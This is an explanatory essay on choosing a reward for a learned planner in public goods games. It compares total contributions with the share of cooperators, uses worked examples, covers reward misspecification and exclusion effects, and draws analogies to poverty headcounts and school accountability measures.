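# Choosing the reward for a learned planner in social dilemmas: total contributions or the share of cooperators

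## The game, the planner and the two rewards

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by not cooperating, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. Overfishing and deforestation are familiar examples, and Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, add internet congestion and the pricing algorithms of competing firms. Machine learning researchers have tried to get groups out of such situations by adding a planner, a learning agent that tries to influence the other members and is rewarded according to how the group behaves or fares. The planner's designer has to define success as a number. Two obvious candidates are the total amount the members contribute and the share of members who cooperate. Whether these are interchangeable depends on the game, on what the planner can do and on how the other members respond.

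### The public goods game

The standard laboratory model of a social dilemma with more than two players is the public goods game. In the version that Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, gave their planners, four members play 25 rounds. At the start of each round every member receives one token and puts any fraction of it, from nothing to all, into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by 1.6 and split the result equally among the four, whoever contributed. Members also keep whatever they held back. With aᵢ for the contribution of member i, that member's payoff in the round is

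rᵢ = (1.6 / 4) × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) + (1 − aᵢ)

A contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens for the group, of which 0.4 returns to the giver. The giver is therefore down 0.6, while the other three are up 1.2 between them. If members give either everything or nothing, the possible outcomes of a round are these:

| Members who give their token | Each giver earns | Each keeper earns | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
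| None | – | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| One | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Two | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Three | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| All four | 1.6 | – | 6.4 |

A giver who switches to keeping gains 0.6 whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, everyone ends the round with 1 token when 1.6 was available. The game therefore meets even the strict definition of a social dilemma, which Fatima and colleagues credit to Dawes: every player has a choice that is better regardless of what the others choose, and when all take it they land on an outcome that is worse for all of them than another one. (Fatima and colleagues themselves use a looser definition, under which selfish play may sometimes end well.)

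For this to hold, the multiplier has to lie between 1 and the number of players, as *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) sets out. Below 1 the pool destroys value, and above 4, in a group of four, players get back more than they contribute. A selfish player's choice depends on the multiplier divided by the group size, which is 0.4 here. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers work on learning agents in which cooperation jumped abruptly from none to moderate, and again from moderate to high, as this ratio varied, so a result at 0.4 may not carry over to other ratios. One advantage of 0.4 is that many people have played the game at that ratio. Swiss students did so in the experiment that introduced the usual way of measuring conditional cooperation, and *The determinants of trust*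 used the same multiplier and group size with large representative samples in six OECD countries.

### Planners and their levers

A planner starts with no information about how to get anyone to cooperate. In each round it observes something about the group, such as the latest contributions, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many games, the training algorithm makes an action more likely if more reward followed it than expected, and less likely if less did. The result is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the planner observes. Kulkarni and Brunswicker used proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. The designer's intentions enter this process only through the reward, so training does not optimise for anything the reward leaves out.

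A planner also needs a lever, meaning something it can change. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's planner is the fourth member of the group and has only its own contribution, which it sets in steps of 0.01. It cannot pay, fine or talk to anyone. Other projects have handed over stronger levers:

- **Payments and fines.** The planning agent in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) hands out extra rewards and punishments to players who are themselves learning. They learned to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with it and failed to without it.
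- **Taxes.** The AI Economist, a system by Zheng and colleagues that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, sets a tax schedule for a simulated population of workers.
- **The division of resources.** In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the planner decides how to allocate a shared resource among neighbours in a network.
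- **Links.** A planner by McKee and colleagues, which Kulkarni and Brunswicker cite as a forerunner of their own, recommends making or breaking connections between members.

### The rewards in symbols

Let members 1, 2 and 3 be the ordinary members, and let member 4 be the planner, with its contribution written p instead of a₄. The total reward for a round is the sum of what the others contribute:

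T = a₁ + a₂ + a₃

The share reward needs one more ingredient, a cooperation line c, which is the contribution above which a member counts as a cooperator:

F = (number of ordinary members with aᵢ > c) / (number of members)

Kulkarni and Brunswicker set the threshold for cooperation at 0.5. They count cooperators among only three of the four group members but divide by four, so the share reward can't exceed 0.75. This doesn't change the best policy, because it scales every reward by the same factor. With either reward, the planner tries to maximize the sum over the 25 rounds. Kulkarni and Brunswicker trained one planner on each reward and found no significant difference between the results.

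Their abstract describes the total reward as maximizing the "total game return", which is a little misleading, because the formula adds up contributions and not earnings. Earnings are a third quantity, the group payoff W, which is the sum of what all members earn in the game. To get it, add the four payoff formulas together. Each member receives 0.4 times the pool, so the four shares come to 1.6 times the pool. The tokens that members kept come to 4 minus the pool. Writing S for all contributions, the planner's included:

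W = 1.6 S + (4 − S) = 4 + 0.6 S

Group payoff ranges from 4, when nobody gives, to 6.4, when everybody gives everything. Each token given adds 0.6, no matter who gives it, so a policy that maximizes total contributions also maximizes group payoff. The share of cooperators has no such fixed relation to group payoff, because it depends only on whether each member's contribution is large enough to count as cooperation.

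The link between contributions and welfare depends on the rules of this game, though, and small changes to them break it. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, ran a variant in which members start with 20 tokens and keeping x of them earns 1.18x − 0.03x² pounds, so each extra token kept is worth less than the one before. Suppose two members give 20 tokens between them. Their kept tokens earn £17.60 in total if each gives 10, but £11.60 if one gives all 20 and the other gives nothing. The group is £6 poorer in the second case, even though total contributions are the same. Contributions and welfare also diverge when the planner's interventions cost money, which is why some designers use net welfare, the group payoff minus the planner's spending.

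### What a planner can do at the members' expense

The other members have their own aims, which neither reward measures. Suppose one member gives a full token in every round and everyone else, including the planner, gives nothing. After 25 rounds that member has 10 tokens, when keeping everything would have left them with 25, and everyone else has 35. Group payoff has gone up, and the planner has earned 25 points under the total reward from the contributions of the one person its presence may have hurt. It would have earned reward under the share of cooperators too.

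There is a subtler problem, which is that the planner's own earnings sit inside W. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) does its accounting in a similar way, defining social welfare as the rewards of the agent and of the principal who steers it, added together. That makes sense if the planner stands for somebody. If it is a piece of software with no use for tokens, the sum to look at is what the three ordinary members earn:

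r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 3 + 0.2 T + 1.2 p

A token contributed by one of the three raises their joint earnings by only 0.2, because a quarter of every payout goes to the planner. A token from the planner raises them by 1.2. Under the total reward, the planner gets a full point for the first token and nothing for the second, except to the extent that its own giving leads the others to give. A planner that gets all three to contribute everything while contributing nothing itself earns the maximum on both rewards. The members then get 1.2 tokens each per round, when they would get 1.6 if the planner also gave. They are still better off than if nobody gave, so the harm is milder than the lone giver's, but neither reward would push the planner to contribute.

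Switching to a welfare measure still leaves the planner's designer to choose a welfare function. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies incentive schemes under individual rationality, the requirement that taking part should leave no member worse off. It shows that the choice of welfare function limits what individual members can get. The choice also matters in taxation. How the AI Economist's tax schedules rank against older ones depends on the welfare function, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

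### Conditional cooperation

A planner that can influence others only through its own contribution can succeed only if they react to what they see, and many people do. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others contribute more. The classic evidence comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), in which 44 students in Zurich played the 0.4 game once, for money, with 20 tokens each. Each student named a contribution and also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw made one member's table binding in each group, so the entries could affect earnings. Because the students played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation, and a selfish player should have written 0 in all 21 boxes.

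Thirteen students did so, and twenty-two were conditional cooperators. Six gave more as others gave more, up to about half the endowment, and then cut back. The remaining three fitted no type. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most deviations were in the selfish direction, with about 12% of the entries in their tables above what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues thought this could explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. If people aim slightly below the average they see, the average falls, and then they aim below the new average. Fischbacher and Gächter later argued in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) that this imperfect matching does drive the decline.

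The basic pattern has held up well in the laboratory. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the predominant type and free riding was frequent. Among the 148 participants of Fallucchi and colleagues, 52.7% were conditional cooperators and 22.3% were free riders. The proportions vary with the sample and the set-up. In an online questionnaire without payment, *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* classed 80.4% of 265 Hungarian respondents as conditional cooperators by the usual rule, though only 42.6% matched the others' contributions exactly. Outside the standard game, Malthouse et al. (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, identified conditional cooperation and early contributions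 as the two ways groups everywhere managed to provide public solutions.

Researchers still dispute why people behave like this. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about groupmates' choices from information about one's own payoff in a study of 616 Swiss participants. They concluded that much of the decline in contributions comes from confused players learning which choices earn them more. Wang, Li and Wang (2024) argued against this account in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, finding that people contribute significantly more when playing with humans than with computers. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of participants in the second of Wang and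 colleagues' studies got a question about the game's incentives wrong after passing the entry quiz. Fallucchi and colleagues have perhaps the best evidence that at least the close matchers understand what they are doing. When the incentives changed, most of these players kept matching only where it made the group better off. The dispute matters for a planner because confused players may stop following its example once they understand the game, whereas people who follow a norm may continue.

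The pattern is also less universal than the laboratory work suggests. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit asked community members in rural Mozambique what they would give to a new public programme, depending on how many others gave. The standard types did not fit 57% of them. For donations of money, 30% were counter-conditional, giving less as others gave more. In a group of such people, a planner that tried to raise contributions by setting an example would lower them.

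## Checking whether the two rewards can disagree

In the simplest version of the game, the designer's choice makes no difference. Suppose the group always has the same n members, every member gets the same endowment e in every round, and each gives either all of it or nothing. If K members give in some round, the total is e × K and the share of cooperators is K / n, so

T = (e × n) × F

With four members and one token each, the total reward is always four times the share reward. If three members give, for example, the planner receives 3 points under the total reward and 0.75 under the share reward.

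Write J_T(π) for the sum of the planner's rewards over a whole game, averaged over chance, when it follows policy π under the total reward, and J_F(π) for the same thing under the share reward. Each round's T is e × n times that round's F, however the round turned out, so the sums stand in the same proportion:

J_T(π) = (e × n) × J_F(π)

The factor is positive and doesn't depend on the policy, so if one policy beats another under the total reward, it also beats it under the share reward, and the best policies are the same. This holds however the members respond and whichever lever the planner has, as long as the lever can't change the membership or the endowments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives the general rule for any positive factor. Two training runs could still end differently, by chance or because a learning rate suits one reward scale better than the other.

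Suppose each member gives either a low amount l, below the cooperation line, or a high amount h, above it, rather than nothing or everything. Then T = n × l + (h − l) × K, the number of cooperators times a constant, plus another constant. Adding a constant to every round's reward is also harmless, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. In a game of exactly 25 rounds, this is because every policy gains the same 25 × n × l points. If the game can end early, the constant matters, because the planner collects it only for as long as the game lasts.

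How far can two rewards differ before they disagree about some policy? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving;
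- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Any other difference changes the order of at least two policies, but the same policy may still rank first. So when a game breaks one of the conditions above, the two rewards can disagree, but a planner trained on one may still learn much the same policy as a planner trained on the other.

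### Partial contributions

In the game that Kulkarni and Brunswicker used, members can give any fraction of their token, so the all-or-nothing condition doesn't hold. The table shows four cases with the same multiplier of 1.6, where a member counts as a cooperator if they give more than 0.5 of their token. To keep the arithmetic simple, the group has four ordinary members and doesn't include the planner.

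| Contributions | Total | Share of cooperators | Members earn | Group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 75% | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.55 each | 2.2 | 100% | 1.33 each | 5.32 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 50% | 0.8, 0.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 each | 2 | 0% | 1.3 each | 5.2 |

Three full givers and a free rider contribute more in total than four members who each give 0.55 (3 versus 2.2), but the share of cooperators is lower (75% versus 100%). A planner that could bring about either outcome would choose the first if rewarded for total contributions and the second if rewarded for the share of cooperators. The group earns 0.48 more in the first outcome, but the free rider's payoff rises by more than that. The three givers earn 1.2 each, when they would have earned 1.33 if everyone had given 0.55, so three of the four members have reason to prefer the outcome with the lower total.

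The total reward and the group payoff are the same when two members give everything and two give nothing as when all four give 0.5. The share reward is higher for the unequal outcome, at 50% against 0%, because it counts only contributions over 0.5. In that outcome the two givers end up with 0.8 tokens each, less than the 1 they would have had if nobody had contributed, while the two keepers have 1.8 each. With equal contributions everyone has 1.3.

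A designer who cares how the burden is shared has to measure that separately. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) did so for groups of learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The score is 1 when all four members give 0.5 and about 0.81 when two members contribute and the other two give nothing.

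If each member gave 0.01 more, the share would jump from 0% to 100%, but the total would barely change. The share reward therefore strongly encourages a planner to focus on members just below the cooperation threshold.

This affects a trained planner only if it can steer the group towards one of these outcomes rather than another. A planner that can pay or fine individual members may be able to choose between a few large givers and many moderate ones. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's planner has only its own contribution, which reaches all the others through the same pool, so it has little means of getting three members to give everything while the fourth gives nothing. Their simulated members also tended to drift towards either low or high contributions, which brings the game closer to the two-level case, in which the rewards agree, than its rules suggest. This may partly explain why Kulkarni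 and Brunswicker found no significant difference between their two planners.

### Unequal endowments and unequal productivity

Even when members give all or nothing, the two rewards can disagree if members have different numbers of tokens. Suppose one member has 7 tokens, the other three have 1 each, and the planner can win over either the rich member or the three poor ones. Winning over the rich member brings a total of 7 and a share of 25%, while winning over the poor members brings a total of 3 and a share of 75%. The planner would therefore choose the rich member to maximize total contributions, but the poor members to maximize the share of cooperators.

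Endowments can also become unequal during play. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a game in which ten agents built on large language models start with 10 tokens each and decide in every round what proportion of their current wealth to contribute. The pool is tripled and divided equally. Suppose nine agents contribute everything in the first round and one contributes nothing. The pool grows from 90 tokens to 270 and each agent receives 27, so the free rider, who kept its original 10, starts the next round with 37. Under the total reward, a planner now gains 37 points if the free rider contributes everything, but only 27 if any other agent does. If the planner won over the free rider and lost one of the nine, the total would be 10 points higher than if the same nine had contributed again, while the share of cooperators would be the same.

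The proof above also needs endowments to be equal from round to round, not just within each round, because the factor e × n must stay the same throughout the game. If all ten agents in that game always give everything, their wealth triples every round, and contributions in the tenth round are 19,683 times those in the first. The total reward then depends almost entirely on the last few rounds, while the share reward counts all ten rounds equally.

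Unequal productivity, by contrast, can make both rewards favor the outcome that earns the group less. Suppose each member again has one token, but the rules triple Ann's contribution and multiply everyone else's by only 1.2. If Ann alone gives, the group earns 6 tokens. If Bob and Carol give and Ann doesn't, the group earns only 4.4, but this outcome scores higher on both rewards, with a total of 2 against 1 and a share of 50% against 25%. A designer could instead define the total as what the pool produces, which is 3 tokens when Ann gives and 2.4 when Bob and Carol give. The total reward would then favor Ann's giving, while the share reward would still favor Bob and Carol's.

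### Pools that don't pay in proportion

Many models of collective action have no measure of total contributions separate from the share of cooperators. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, write the value of the pool as a function of the fraction of members who cooperate. This works because every cooperator in their basic model contributes one unit, though they say this assumption can be relaxed. The value may be proportional to the fraction of cooperators, or the pool may become available only when enough people cooperate, as with a protest that achieves nothing below a certain size.

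As long as everyone gives one unit or nothing, contributions and the number of cooperators rise together whatever the shape of this function, so the two rewards can't disagree. But the shape can make both rewards poor guides to how well the group is doing. Suppose that in the four-member game the pool pays out only if it holds at least three tokens, and is otherwise lost. (This is a social dilemma only in the looser sense, since a member who can supply the third token gains 0.2 by doing so.) The group's earnings fall from 4 tokens when nobody gives to 3 when one member gives and 2 when two give, then rise to 5.8 when three give and 6.4 when all do.

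Compare two policies in this game:

| Policy | Average total | Average share | Group earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members give in every round | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| Three members give in half the rounds, nobody in the rest | 1.5 | 37.5% | 4.9 |

Getting two members to give in every round scores higher on both rewards than getting nobody to give, but it leaves the group with half as much. If members can also make partial contributions, the two rewards can disagree, and neither shows when the pool starts to pay out.

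With diminishing returns, the problem is that members can give too much. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a planner hands out units to four players from a common pool that holds at most 200. The players return some units and keep the rest, and whatever they return grows by 40% on its way back. Suppose the planner hands out all 200. The players can refill the pool by returning 1/1.4 of them, about 71% or 143 units, and keeping the other 57. Anything more that they return is wasted, because the pool is already full. A total reward would still be highest when they return all 200 and keep nothing. A share reward that counts anyone who returns at least half as a cooperator would be at its maximum there too, and also when everyone returns 55%, which lets the pool shrink to 154. Koster and colleagues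 avoided both problems by rewarding their planner for the sum of what the players kept over the whole game.

When a few contributors at a time are enough, members may also take turns. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, found that both human groups and groups of learning agents took turns in a game called Clean Up, although they had other options. If one member of four contributes in each round and they rotate, the share of cooperators is 25% in every round, but 100% if the designer counts everyone who contributed at some point in four rounds. The share therefore depends as much on the length of the period as on where the designer draws the line.

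### Changing who is in the group

So far the membership has been fixed. A planner that can change the membership can raise the share reward just by expelling defectors, because the number of members is in the denominator. For example, if a group of ten has six cooperators and the planner expels three of the four defectors, the share of cooperators rises from 60% to 86%. The total stays at 6 tokens, and nobody has become more cooperative.

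The expulsion does change payoffs. With the multiplier at 1.6, the six tokens become 9.6, which is 0.96 each when split among ten members and 1.37 each among seven. The cooperators go from slightly worse off than if nobody gave to clearly better off. If the three expelled members still have their own token, they drop from 1.96 to 1. The total across all ten people is 13.6 tokens in both cases, so the expulsion only transfers tokens from those who leave to those who stay. The defectors may have deserved this, but the share reward would rise just as much if the planner expelled people who were too poor to contribute, or who gave 0.5 when the threshold for cooperating was "over 0.5".

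The total reward is biased in the opposite direction, towards adding members. If ten newcomers join the original group and two of them give their token, the total rises from 6 to 8, while the share falls from 60% to 40%. The original cooperators then get only 0.64 tokens each from the pool, because 12.8 tokens are split among twenty people. As long as the others don't change their behaviour, a newcomer can never lower the total, so this reward never discourages a planner from recruiting. But their behaviour may well change. Fatima and colleagues point to an analysis by Myerson of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation that two players can sustain may break down in a large group. The total reward would reflect such a breakdown only after contributions had fallen. Dividing the total by the current number of members would remove the bias towards recruiting, but it would again reward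 expelling people who give less than average.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives the clearest example of a success measure that hides expulsions. Five agents built on large language models share a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds and vote on laws, including laws that exile members. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. In the harshest setting the sustainable catch falls to 28, enough for only four agents. The main measure counts a run as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, whether or not the group has exiled anyone. In the standard version 2.5% of runs succeeded. Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised this to 27.5%. All eleven successful runs with extended reasoning had reduced the membership, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five agents. A planner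 trained on this measure would receive the same average reward for either change.

In the fishery, every exile law passed when a single agent could enact laws without a vote, but only 15% of runs succeeded, not significantly more than in the standard version.

Koster and colleagues saw something similar with human players. One rule they compared with their planner gives each player resources in proportion to what that player returned in the previous round. A player who returns nothing therefore receives nothing and is permanently excluded. Under this rule, 60% of games ended with at least one player still active, but none ended with all four active. If one player is left and still returns a good part of each allocation, the share of cooperators is 100% of active players but 25% of the original four. The trained planner also excluded free riders, but usually for one to five rounds. At least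 one player was still active at the end of 65% of its games, and all four were active at the end of 55% of those. If the designer counts only active players, much of the difference between the rule and the planner disappears.

Despite these examples, exclusion may do more than inflate a measure of cooperation. *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado, 2023) uses a measure that exclusion can't inflate. Two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in ten-step episodes and can cut or restore the link between them. Ueshima and colleagues counted mutual cooperation only while the agents were linked but divided by all ten steps, so every step apart lowered the score.

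In one condition, one agent always cooperated and the other was free to learn. When the agents couldn't cut the link, the learner exploited its partner and mutual cooperation collapsed. When they could cut it at every step, cooperation dipped partway through training and then recovered. By the end, the cooperative agent chose to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner had defected. The gain in cooperation depended on having a cooperator to start with, since mutual cooperation didn't emerge when Ueshima and colleagues instead programmed one agent to shun defectors and let both learn whether to cooperate.

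Other simulations with learning agents also find that choosing one's company tends to help, under some conditions:

- In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), letting agents select their partners reduced defection and made mutual cooperation common, except when agents could recognise each other. A defector then only had to learn to exploit the partner it had selected, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate against every defector that might select it.
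- In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), cooperation was most likely to emerge when players could opt out of the game. But raising the multiplier didn't always increase it.

If members take from a common stock, exclusion can even raise the group's total earnings. Perolat and colleagues put twelve learning agents in a world where apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and stop growing back in a patch that has been stripped bare. The agents could hit each other with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps. They first learned to harvest so fast that they collected less than half as much as when they acted at random. Then they learned to use the beam, and the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. With the beam disabled, the agents learned to harvest much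 less sustainably. Perolat and colleagues could tell that the recovery came from agents removing each other because they measured the number of agents in play separately. On maps where agents could keep others out of an area, inequality rose.

### A checklist for the designer

Before training, a designer can check the rules of the game and the planner's powers to see whether the choice of reward could matter.

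- Can members give intermediate amounts? If so, the rewards can disagree, unless contributions in practice bunch at two levels on either side of the line.
- Do endowments differ between members, or change from round to round? Either is enough to separate the rewards, even with all-or-nothing giving.
- Can the planner treat members differently? If it can, it can trade a few large givers against many moderate ones, and any disagreement between the rewards is more likely to show up in what it learns.
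- Does every contributed token add the same amount to group payoff? If not, agreement between the two rewards is no comfort, and group payoff is the safer thing to measure.
- Can anyone join, leave or lose access to the game? If so, the share should keep the original membership as its denominator, with removals reported separately, and a total reward needs a limit on recruitment.

A quick test is to simulate very different policies, including deliberately bad ones, and plot each policy's summed reward for total contributions against its summed reward for the share of cooperators. If the points lie on a rising straight line, the choice of reward probably doesn't matter for policies of that kind. If one policy has the higher total and another has the higher share, the designer has to decide which outcome is better for the group.

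## Setting the line between cooperating and defecting

When members can give any fraction of a token, a reward based on the share of cooperators needs a line between cooperating and defecting, and where the designer sets it can change which group scores higher. Suppose all four members of one group give 0.35 tokens each, while in another group two members give 0.6 each and two give 0.1 each. Both groups contribute 1.4 tokens in total. If the line is at 0.3, the first group has 100% cooperators and the second has 50%. If the line is at 0.5, the first group has none and the second still has 50%.

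In some games, there is a natural place to draw the line between cooperating and defecting. For example, if the pool pays out only when it holds at least three tokens, four members who contribute equally must give 0.75 each, so the line can be set there. The standard game has no such point, because every token adds the same amount to the group's payoff.

A line can also come from the way members learn. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated players who compare each round's payoff with a fixed aspiration. A satisfied player does more of what it just did, and a dissatisfied one does less. With graded contributions it isn't obvious what the player just did, since a contribution of 0.35 could pass for cooperating or for defecting. Ezaki and colleagues settled this with a line. A satisfied player at or above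 it raises its expected contribution, and a satisfied player below it gives even less. The players behaved like conditional cooperators with lines from 0.1 to 0.4, but only weakly so at 0.5. If real members learn like this, there is a case for giving the planner the same line, because a member who crosses it starts to respond to good rounds by giving more. (Kulkarni and Brunswicker, who adapted this model, set the planner's line slightly above the members'.)

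With human players, exactly half the endowment is an awkward place to draw the line. For example, the few Zurich students who raised their contributions only up to about half might count as cooperators if the threshold is "at least half" but not if it is "more than half".

### What the planner gains by moving one member

Suppose a member's contribution varies from round to round and follows a normal distribution around an expected value m, with standard deviation σ. The chance that it exceeds the line c is

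P(a > c) = Φ((m − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The slope of this chance is the number of expected cooperators the planner gains per unit of expected contribution:

dP/dm = φ((m − c) / σ) / σ

where φ is the height of the bell curve. With a line of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which is the value in both sets of simulations, the gains are these:

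| Expected contribution | Chance of counting as a cooperator | Gain in expected cooperators per unit | Gain in total per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.99 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 1.21 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.27 | 1 |

The scale of a reward is arbitrary, so values can be compared only within a column. A small increase from a member at 0.5 raises the share reward about 7.4 times as much as the same increase from a member at 0.1, while the total reward rises by the same amount whichever member makes the increase.

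If the planner raises a member's contribution from 0 to 1, it gains 0.99 expected cooperators under the share reward and 1 token under the total reward. So the share reward doesn't undervalue a complete change of behaviour, but nearly all of the gain comes in the middle of that range. Moving a member from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.017 expected cooperators, so a planner that starts with a group of near-total free riders gets little reward for its first improvements.

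The limits at 0 and 1 reduce this difference. Ezaki and colleagues redraw any contribution that falls outside the permitted range, so a member whose distribution is centred on 0.1 gives more than 0.1 on average, and shifting the centre raises that average by only about half the shift. For each unit increase in the actual average contribution, the gain under the share reward is 2.12 with the centre at 0.5, 1.53 at 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.63 at 0.1 or 0.9. The ratio between the middle and the ends drops from 7.4 to about 3.4.

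The gains also depend on how much each member's contributions vary. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain is about 8 for a member at the line and almost zero for one expected to give 0.3, so the share planner is rewarded almost only for influencing members very close to the line. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a member expected to give 0.51 counts as a cooperator in only 52% of rounds, so the planner benefits from raising that member's contributions further, and it has to raise them to about 0.76 to reach 90%. The two rewards therefore favor more similar actions when contributions vary more.

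### Dividing a limited budget

Now suppose the planner can influence members individually and can raise their contributions by a total of 0.3. Dan is expected to give 0.45, Eve 0.40 and Frank 0.05, and the line is again 0.5. The table shows the number of cooperators if everyone gives exactly what is expected, and the expected number if contributions vary with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| How the planner spends the 0.3 | Dan, Eve, Frank | Cooperators, no variation | Expected cooperators, with variation | Total |
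|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| On Dan and Eve | 0.575, 0.575, 0.05 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Equally on all three | 0.55, 0.50, 0.15 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| On Frank | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.20 |

Without variation, Dan needs slightly more than 0.05 to cross the line and Eve slightly more than 0.10. This leaves the share planner with about half its budget, which has no use because Frank needs 0.45. With variation, the planner can put the whole budget to use, but it still does best by moving Dan and Eve further past the line instead of spending on Frank.

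The three ways of spending the money earn the total planner the same reward, but it may still treat members unevenly. If the same effort raises Frank's contribution by less than Dan's, the total planner will neglect Frank too, because he is harder to persuade rather than because of his distance from the line.

A planner that can influence members only through its own contribution can't choose between Dan and Frank. It may still have to choose between ways of giving that help different groups, or the same group at different times. The share reward would favour giving when many members are near the line.

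### How headcount targets have worked elsewhere

Economists have faced a similar choice in measuring poverty for decades. The headcount ratio is the share of people below a poverty line, while the poverty gap adds up how far below it they are. If "poor" means contributing too little to count as a cooperator, the headcount ratio is one minus the share of cooperators. Maximizing total contributions, T, is the same as minimizing the poverty gap with the line at a full token, since the members' shortfalls then add up to the number of members minus T.

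In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, Bourguignon and Fields (1990) worked out how a government should divide a fixed budget among the poor to reduce each poverty measure as much as possible. They assumed that it could give any amount to any poor person. To minimise the headcount, it should start with the richest of the poor and lift as many people over the poverty line as the money allows. The poverty gap falls by the same amount however the government divides the money, as long as nobody ends up above the line. To minimise measures that square each person's shortfall, it should give everything to the poorest.

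Bourguignon and Fields give an example with ten poor people and a poverty line of $20. One person has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90, and the government has $10.10 to spend. Under the headcount, the government should lift the person with $19.90 and one of those with $10 to the line, leaving the poorest person with $0.10. Under a squared measure, it should raise the poorest person first and end with nine people on about $10.02. Bourguignon and Fields used the example to study a measure by Amartya Sen that combines the headcount, the average shortfall and inequality among the poor. Under Sen's measure, the best plan is to spend $0.10 on the richest poor person and the remaining $10 on the poorest.

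The World Bank's *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives an example similar to that of Dan, Eve and Frank. A policy maker with $1,000 and a headcount target spends $100 on one person and $300 on another to bring them up to the poverty line. The remaining $600 can't lift either of the two poorest people out of poverty, so the target gives the policy maker no incentive to spend it.

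Bourguignon and Fields also note that the headcount could fall further if the government took money from the poorest and gave it to people near the line. They rule this out by assumption. A planner's designer might need to rule out something similar, because under the share reward, a planner trying to get Eve to cooperate loses almost nothing by discouraging Frank from giving his last 0.05.

These results show what an ideal optimiser would do, while schools offer evidence of what happens when people work towards a headcount. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines two reforms in Chicago's public schools, one introduced by the district in 1996 and the other by the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002. Both attached consequences to the number of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the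 middle of the achievement distribution, but not among the lowest achievers.

England changed its headline measure for secondary schools in a way much like switching from the share reward to the total reward. The old measure was the percentage of pupils who got at least five good grades, including English and maths, in the exams taken at 16. FFT Education Datalab's *School accountability and fairness* (2020) explains that this gave schools an incentive to focus resources on pupils who might narrowly reach that threshold. Its replacement, Progress 8, announced in 2013, averages the progress of everyone in the year group, so every pupil's progress counts equally.

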